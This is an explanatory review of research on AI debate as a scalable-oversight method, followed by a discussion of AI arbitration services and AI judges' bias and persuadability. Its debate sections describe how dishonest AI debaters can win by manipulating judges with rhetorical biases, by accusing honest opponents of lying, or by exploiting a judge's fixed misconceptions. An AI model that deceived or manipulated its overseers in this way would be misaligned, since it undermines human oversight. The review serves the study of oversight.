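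In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues gave the human judges a simple instruction rather than asking them to penalize lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters also make mistakes and a judge can't always tell a mistake from a lie. The judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway. This discourages lying, but some dishonest debaters exploited it and won by convincing the judge that the honest debater had lied.

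### Arguments too long to check

Bob can easily find a false subtotal, but flaws in real arguments may be much harder to find. Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob is sure the conclusion is false but would need years to find the flawed step. If he challenges a step at random, the judge will probably find it sound, and Alice will win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

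Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed part of this problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. They considered questions that a person could settle by following a long procedure that consults human judgment at certain points. One debater writes out the procedure, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, and that a dishonest one gains nothing from vastly more. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the procedure, so the result doesn't help an honest debater who faces a 100-step argument and cannot follow it.

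*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) lets Bob express doubt without locating the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one where she thinks his probability is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob can compete with Alice if she is no better than he is at predicting which claims are true.

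The guarantee for an honest Alice requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in these probabilities. The 100-step argument isn't stable. If every step has to hold and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 37% chance, but this falls to 13% if each step has a 98% chance. A true claim may therefore lose if it can be supported only by an argument like this.

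These protocols reduce the number of questions that reach the judge, but they don't correct the judge's answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

### Random errors and fixed ones

Suppose the judge in the first example gets one addition in ten wrong, at random. A developer can ask the judge for the sum of 8 and 5 nine times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than once in 1,000 debates.

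Now suppose the judge never slips but firmly believes that 8 and 5 make 15. There are 45 possible sums of two digits from 1 to 9, and this judge gets 44 of them right. Asked nine times for the sum of 8 and 5, the judge answers 15 every time. If Alice claims 46 and Bob traces the mistake to exactly the right place, the judge will still rule for Alice.

Testing the judge on random sums would show 98% accuracy, but the debaters choose which sum the judge sees. After enough training, Alice will claim two too many whenever she can put an 8 next to a 5. A judge with the random errors is less accurate on a single question, but a developer can correct those errors by repeating the question, and Alice can't plan around them.

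### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In 2025 Irving proposed a protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose in advance a set of up to a fraction ε of all questions, and on those his answer replaces the judge's.

Let ε be 3%, so that Bob can overrule the judge on one of the 45 sums. If Alice falsely claims 46, he picks 8 + 5 and answers 13, and her claim fails. But he can also use this power dishonestly. If Alice truthfully claims 44, he can pick the same sum and answer 15. She then has to reach 44 without using that sum, which she can do because Bob fixed his choice first. She might pair the 8 with the 2 and the 5 with the 6.

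Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. False claims then lose, even if the judge has fixed misconceptions. Some true claims also lose, because the only argument for them depends on a few questions that Bob can corrupt. Under the error test described earlier, the protocol is deliberately biased against Alice.

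The guarantee depends on how the developer measures ε. A judge who is wrong on 1% of everyday questions may be wrong on most of the strange ones that trained debaters raise. If the developer measures ε on the questions that come up in debates, they can see what those questions are but have to assume that the judge is right on nearly all of them. If the developer uses everyday questions instead, Bob may be able to overrule the judge on almost everything that matters to one obscure dispute, because those questions are such a small part of the total.

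Bob's set is also too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, question by question, whether Bob overrules the judge. The developer can check on a sample of questions that the copy doesn't overrule the judge too often. However, the copy has to anticipate the whole debate. Irving suggests choosing ε by comparing the judge's answers with those of larger teams of experts who take more time, or by raising ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lowering it a little. The second method finds the largest ε at which debates still produce useful results, but this may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

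### What rhetoric does to human judges

Two experiments from October 2026 tested people as judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave each of 369 people one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, both using the same evidence. Participants earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

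In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known human bias. They used four techniques: presenting information early to anchor the judge's view, adding length, including a logical fallacy, and using professional jargon. They applied each technique to the true accusation in some debates and to the false one in others. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If each suspect would otherwise get half the votes, the manipulated side would get about 59%.

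The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for added length. None was statistically significant alone, so the experiment shows that the techniques worked as a group but not which ones were effective.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to manipulation that had already worked on a model, and ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy. On the other hand, these techniques came from a list, while a debater in training can try thousands of variations and keep the best.

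The 88 participants who later identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising manipulation may have protected them. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the study used only four stories and never changed the order within any of them, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. The two rates average about 52%, barely better than guessing.

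### Judges who already have an opinion

The second October experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts out mistaken. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five versions of a task in which they chose between two statements, read what the AI had written, and chose again. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they wrote their arguments simultaneously so that neither had the last word.

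In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI consultant arguing for one answer, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while they became more confident.

The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 afterwards. The group began below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and guessed again would also have improved, to about 50%. Getting 53 right out of 92 is not reliably better than chance. Accuracy in a separate group, which read debates before a group discussion, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers combined the two groups, 61.3% were right after the debate, which is clearly above chance. Debate probably helped, but by less than the 16-point rise in the first group.

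AI judges started from a very different position:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts already, so a debate could add little. The accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell to about chance.

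Carro and colleagues then used the system prompt to give AI judges a true or false belief about the general subject. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate reinforced both kinds of belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and the accuracy of its judges with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. The prompt told judges to hold the assigned view but revise it if given strong reasons, so some of these differences may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

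In 2025, Rahman and colleagues used debates about COVID-19 and climate change to study the effect of judges' prior beliefs. People judged more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had more errors to correct. A debate can therefore raise average accuracy while leaving most of a biased judge's errors in place.

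A judge may also hold a belief about the debater. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that experiments often assign an AI adviser the wrong answer half of the time, so trusting it doesn't help. In real use, the AI is usually right, and people know it. In their preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 Turbo alone got 75% of questions right. People who could chat with it got 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%. In a later experiment, 106 people spent weeks checking GPT-4's answers through online research. Afterward, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

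A judge who always defers to a model that is right 75% of the time gets a respectable score of 75% without evaluating any arguments. If the model improves to 95%, so does the judge's score, but the judge still catches none of the model's mistakes. The experiment tested a single exchange of arguments, so it provides little evidence about longer debates.

The debaters' own beliefs can affect the verdict too. In 2025 Carro and several of the same colleagues asked models which side they preferred on subjective questions, then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. This helps the judge if their beliefs are mostly true, but makes a wrong verdict more likely when the debaters share a mistaken belief. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favour. Assigning the sides prevents this, but one debater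 then has to argue against its own view and may do so less persuasively.

### Does a jury cancel out the bias?

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examined these problems in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. A jury can outvote one member who believes that 8 and 5 make 15, but like the panels described earlier, it can't correct a misconception that all its members share.

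Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read debates and counted each group's votes, without any discussion. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the person's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. These results reuse the individual answers, so they are not separate evidence that debate works. Voting amplifies whichever way most people lean, which was slightly towards the wrong answer before the debate and more often towards the right one afterwards. Weighting by confidence makes sense here because people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

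No voting method significantly improved the AI panels, and panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. In half of the panels, the researchers had prompted a majority of the judges to hold a false belief, so a vote could succeed there only if the debate changed at least one judge's mind. The judges in each panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and Yang and colleagues have found that AI jurors' errors are strongly correlated even without prompted beliefs.

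Discussion made these uniform panels worse. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that did not need a consensus, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Nobody tested voting with mixed panels.

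### When a critic helps a weak AI judge

Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters opposite answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a looser arrangement in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges the solution. They compared this with consultancy for five pairs of models, without training any of them.

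Their measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so always saying "correct" earns a low score. The critic raised it substantially for three pairs and made no difference for the other two:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
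| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might claim that a program fails on a certain input, and the judge would work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. With only five pairs, the researchers cannot tell how much of the success came from the critic's advantage, the judge's checking, or the models' general ability.

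Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The trained critic described earlier, by contrast, made a judge reject more and more correct answers. The difference is consistent with the critics' incentives, since nobody had rewarded the critics here for winning.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later exchanges had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues note that this doesn't show that replies are useless in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn helped a weakened judge.

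### Can models replace the human judges?

Almost all of the large models judged the questions about science and technology more accurately than the human participants did, but they did well because they already knew most of the answers. Developers need debate for questions the judge can't answer alone, and the evidence for AI judges on those questions is more mixed. The critic study supports using AI judges if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. A judge too weak to check those claims can become much less accurate, as Gemma did.

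The evidence for human judges is not much firmer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that people chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not read, so a debate gave the judge new information. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations caused most of the mistakes in debates. In the detective-story debates, the judges had not read the story either, and they did little better than guessing. All these judges were paid volunteers, and most spent only minutes on a case. Nobody has yet run the same debates before trained human experts and strong AI judges on questions that neither can answer alone.

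Some people judge debates better than others, and a model can outperform the average participant. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Developers can't assume this result will carry over to another model or subject, because the models in the table above responded differently to the same debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before each new use, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. That check requires some questions with known answers.

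A judge's accuracy in such a check doesn't show which of its mistakes a trained debater could exploit. Different people are likely to have different misconceptions, so a debater who learns to exploit one person's may fail with the next judge. A single AI judge has the same misconceptions in every debate, and training gives the debaters thousands of attempts to find them. People are too slow to judge all those debates, but a developer can have them re-judge a random sample and look for arguments that persuade the AI judge but not people.

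## How is neutrality secured when an AI decides disputes between people?

When an AI judge scores debates in training, people can check a sample of its verdicts. But in a dispute between people, such as one over who pays for a leaking roof, each party cares about the verdict in their own case, so one well-documented service has a person review every decision.

### A draft award and a human signature

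The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit provider of private dispute resolution, introduced its AI Arbitrator in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system handles two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards (arbitrators' written decisions). Experts labelled further examples to refine it.

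Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides must agree to use the system. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay, and a respondent who brings a counterclaim pays another $2,500. After the parties have filed their arguments and commented on the AI's summaries, the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the award before signing it.

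The fee doesn't depend on who wins, so it creates no direct financial reason to favour either side. But if the human arbitrator's share is also fixed, the arbitrator earns nothing extra for spending an hour rewriting the draft.

The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. This removes the lists of names that experienced firms used to their advantage against consumers, but the system now chooses who checks its work, and the rules give no criteria for the choice. A party can object to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias. As written, the rule has the AAA replace the arbitrator after any such objection without first deciding whether it was justified, so a firm that knows the roster could still use objections to remove arbitrators it dislikes.

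The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the human role in different ways. Its rules call the AI's output a "preliminary decision", while its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the AI as mainly an analytical and summarising tool. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the AAA's chief technology officer as saying the idea is "to let the AI lead", with a human reviewing and validating its output. The parties see the AI's summaries but not its analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human changed.

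The training data is another possible source of partiality. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), the lawyer Omer Er warns that past awards contain the biases of the people who wrote them. The human arbitrators who check the drafts come from the same profession, and any who share these biases are unlikely to notice them.

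### A judge named in the contract

In February 2025 a start-up called Fortuna Arbitration launched Arbitrus.ai, which it claimed could fully replace human arbitrators. LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge?* (2025) reports the company's promise of unbiased decisions within 72 hours for about $10,000, compared with an average of $100,000 for ordinary arbitration. The rules that Fortuna Arbitration (2025) published show how differently a company can organise such a service:

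| | AAA's AI Arbitrator | Arbitrus.ai, under its 2025 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Past AAA awards and expert-labelled examples | May include the parties' anonymised cases, unless they pay to opt out |
| Who chooses it | Both parties, once there is a dispute | Usually a contract clause signed before any dispute |
| Price | $2,500 for each side's claims | Set by the contract or the company, with separate agreements possible |
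| Human review | Every award | Optional, at the company's discretion |
| Predictions before filing | A simulator for one party's use | The company may sell them to one or both parties |

Fortuna's rules provided some equal treatment by requiring it to offer both parties any first-time discount it gave to one. But a company that writes the arbitration clause into thousands of contracts is worth far more to the operator than a person who signs one of them. Even if nobody adjusts the model for that company, the operator has the kind of interest that Hobbes called an unavoidable bribe.

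### What an experienced party can learn

A party can gain from experience with an AI judge even without influence over the operator. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit its case before filing and receive a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator's. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties that they can use it for a trial run of their documents.

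A simulator that predicts the AI's verdicts can help people settle a hopeless case early, but it can also help a party choose its judge. Suppose the AI and an ordinary arbitrator would reach different results in 20 disputes out of 100, and the AI would favour the respondent in ten of those and the claimant in the other ten. If either judge decided all 20, the respondent would win ten. A respondent that can predict the AI's verdicts agrees to use it in the ten it would win, leaves the other ten to the arbitrator, and wins all 20. The respondent gains even though both judges are impartial between claimants and respondents. A real simulator would predict less well, and a claimant with the same information could refuse to start an AI case that it expected to lose.

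Fortuna's rules went further by letting either party buy a prediction without disclosing the purchase. They prohibited purchases after a case was filed, but a party could still compare predictions for different versions of its argument before filing, much as a policy in training tries different answers on a fixed judge.

These advantages matter most where one side has many cases. Construction companies may use the AAA's system repeatedly, and the AAA plans to extend it next to disputes between health insurers and the providers they pay, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). These disputes are numerous and usually involve smaller sums, so the same insurers are likely to return often. Giving both parties the same simulator and the same number of trials would reduce the insurer's advantage, though it would still learn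 from its earlier cases.

### Does a model decide like a judge?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment with GPT-4o that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

In an experiment comparing GPT-4o with human judges, precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant influenced it less than it had influenced the judges. If sympathy is legally irrelevant, the model was more impartial in this respect. But the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* includes another reading, that the judges' response reflects wisdom. The experiment can't settle which reading is right,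 because that depends on what ought to count as merit. The comparison is also small, with one case, one model from 2024 and only about eight human judges for each version of the case.

Real parties also present arguments, and some can afford better ones. A judge has to be open to persuasion without just siding with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 judge set-ups on 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one of the original judges dissented in every appeal, so competent people could disagree about the answer.

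Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. In each trial, the judge read the facts and two arguments by different models, with the advocates assigned to the sides at random. A judge that ignored the arguments would therefore give each advocate about half of the wins. The researchers measured how far the results departed from this:

persuadability = |wins for advocate 1 − wins for advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

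An advocate that wins 75% of the time gives a score of 0.25. The table converts the scores back into win rates for five of the judges:

| Judge | Strongest advocate against weakest | Stronger advocate, averaged over all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–67% | 60–61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–72% | 60–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–75% | 60–61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76–82% | 67–70% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90–91% | 69–70% |

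(The ranges cover two versions of the experiment. The first four judges used their higher reasoning settings.)

Across all 24,000 trials, the stronger advocate's average win rate ranged from 58% to about 70%, depending on the judge. The lower figures are close to the average of about 54% that a judge tossing a coin would produce. With roughly 100 trials for each pair of advocates, one will usually finish slightly ahead by luck, though luck cannot explain a rate of 90%.

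In one version the advocates received only the facts and the legal question, and in the other they also received the arguments from the real case. If the stronger advocates had won mainly by finding points that the weaker ones missed, giving both sides those arguments should have narrowed the gap between them. The gap hardly changed for most judges, which suggests that presentation mattered, though a stronger model may also develop the same point better.

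A low score doesn't prove good judgment, because a judge that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one also looks hard to persuade. The lowest rate for the strongest advocate against the weakest was 63%, and the judge was GPT-5 nano, a small model set to minimal reasoning. Suttle and Lillis concluded from further trials that failure to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones explains some of the low scores.

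A persuadable judge could pass the swap test described earlier, because it favours whichever side has the better advocate. But if one party can always pay for the better advocate, that party will keep winning close cases. Suttle points out that nobody yet knows whether human judges are harder to sway, since finding out would require similar experiments on them.

### A reviewer who makes the process look fair

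People generally consider a machine's decision less fair than the same kind of decision by a human judge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human reviewer changes this. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who saw the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

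Adding a human reviewer removed the difference in perceived fairness among White and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals. This happened even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Suppose an AI drafts decisions in 100 disputes and gets 20 wrong, always at the expense of subcontractors. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes leaves 10 wrong awards against subcontractors, while one who catches a tenth leaves 18. If people respond as the participants did, they will consider the two procedures about equally fair, although the second wrongs subcontractors nearly twice as often.

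Court rules on apparent bias protect public confidence. The operator of an AI judge can gain that confidence by having a person sign its decisions, and then has less reason to measure its bias. A better check would be to have human arbitrators decide a random sample of the disputes without seeing the AI's draft, then compare how often each type of party wins in their decisions and in the AI's. This would reveal a bias that the arbitrators don't share, whereas a reviewer who reads the draft first may follow it.

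### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it helps courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. According to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, the classification also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible biases and design the systems so that a person can override them. Institutions that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

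These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for courts and dispute resolution as 2 December 2027.

*Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) concludes that the courts' oversight duty is too big a task for the judges who review each output to handle alone. One difficulty is that a judge who sees a single recommendation may find it reasonable even if the system favours landlords in a thousand similar cases, so somebody has to examine the cases together.

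Courts outside the EU can also intervene after an award is made. Suttle reports that a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be drafted largely by AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect reliance on AI if the award had no obvious flaws, such as invented sources.

### Should a machine decide at all?

Some critics object to AI adjudication even if it is accurate. They commonly argue that a losing party is entitled to the real reasons for the decision, which developers often can't extract from a modern AI system. Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that people should not delegate a judge's task to AI because its decisions lack a normative rationale, meaning reasons about what ought to be done. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discusses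 the legal scholar Aziz Huq's reply that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, challenges both sides. Hercules is the ideal judge imagined by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Cox argues that real judges sometimes know all the facts and still don't know what they ought to do. She calls this normative uncertainty.

A judge might be 60% sure that a strict reading of a contract is right, so A should win, and 40% sure that a more lenient reading is right, so B should win. Wrongly ruling against A would cause a small loss, counted as 1, while wrongly ruling against B would destroy a business, counted as 5. The expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2 from ruling for A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from ruling for B. The judge may reasonably rule for B, then write an opinion defending the lenient reading without disclosing their belief that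 it was probably wrong. Cox concludes that even a well-behaved human judge doesn't generally give the complete and accurate explanation that critics demand of machines.

But the same uncertainty weakens the case for machines, because calling their decisions better assumes that somebody knows what a good decision is. Developers usually have to choose an objective in advance. If they choose the strict reading because it is more likely to be right, the machine rules for A every time, whatever the stakes. Cox also objects that picking a rule violates dominance, the principle that nobody should choose an option that is worse than another on some views and better on none. If two awards are equally good under the strict reading but one is much better under the lenient reading, a machine built only on the strict reading would rate them equally and could choose the worse one.

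Her objection also applies to judges trained on past awards, even though nobody writes a rule into them. As with the annotators' labels described earlier, a judge rewarded only for matching those awards learns to side with the majority every time. Her objection is weaker against a system that reports how likely each reading is and how serious a mistake would be, and leaves the choice to a person.

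Cox's reply does not answer the objection that machines are unaccountable. Suttle argues that public power is compatible with citizens' equal status only if somebody is accountable for its use. The objection is stronger against AI judges in courts, which can compel people to appear, than against a service both parties choose after a dispute has begun. An arbitration clause falls in between, because a customer may have accepted the AI judge years earlier, in a contract the other side wrote.
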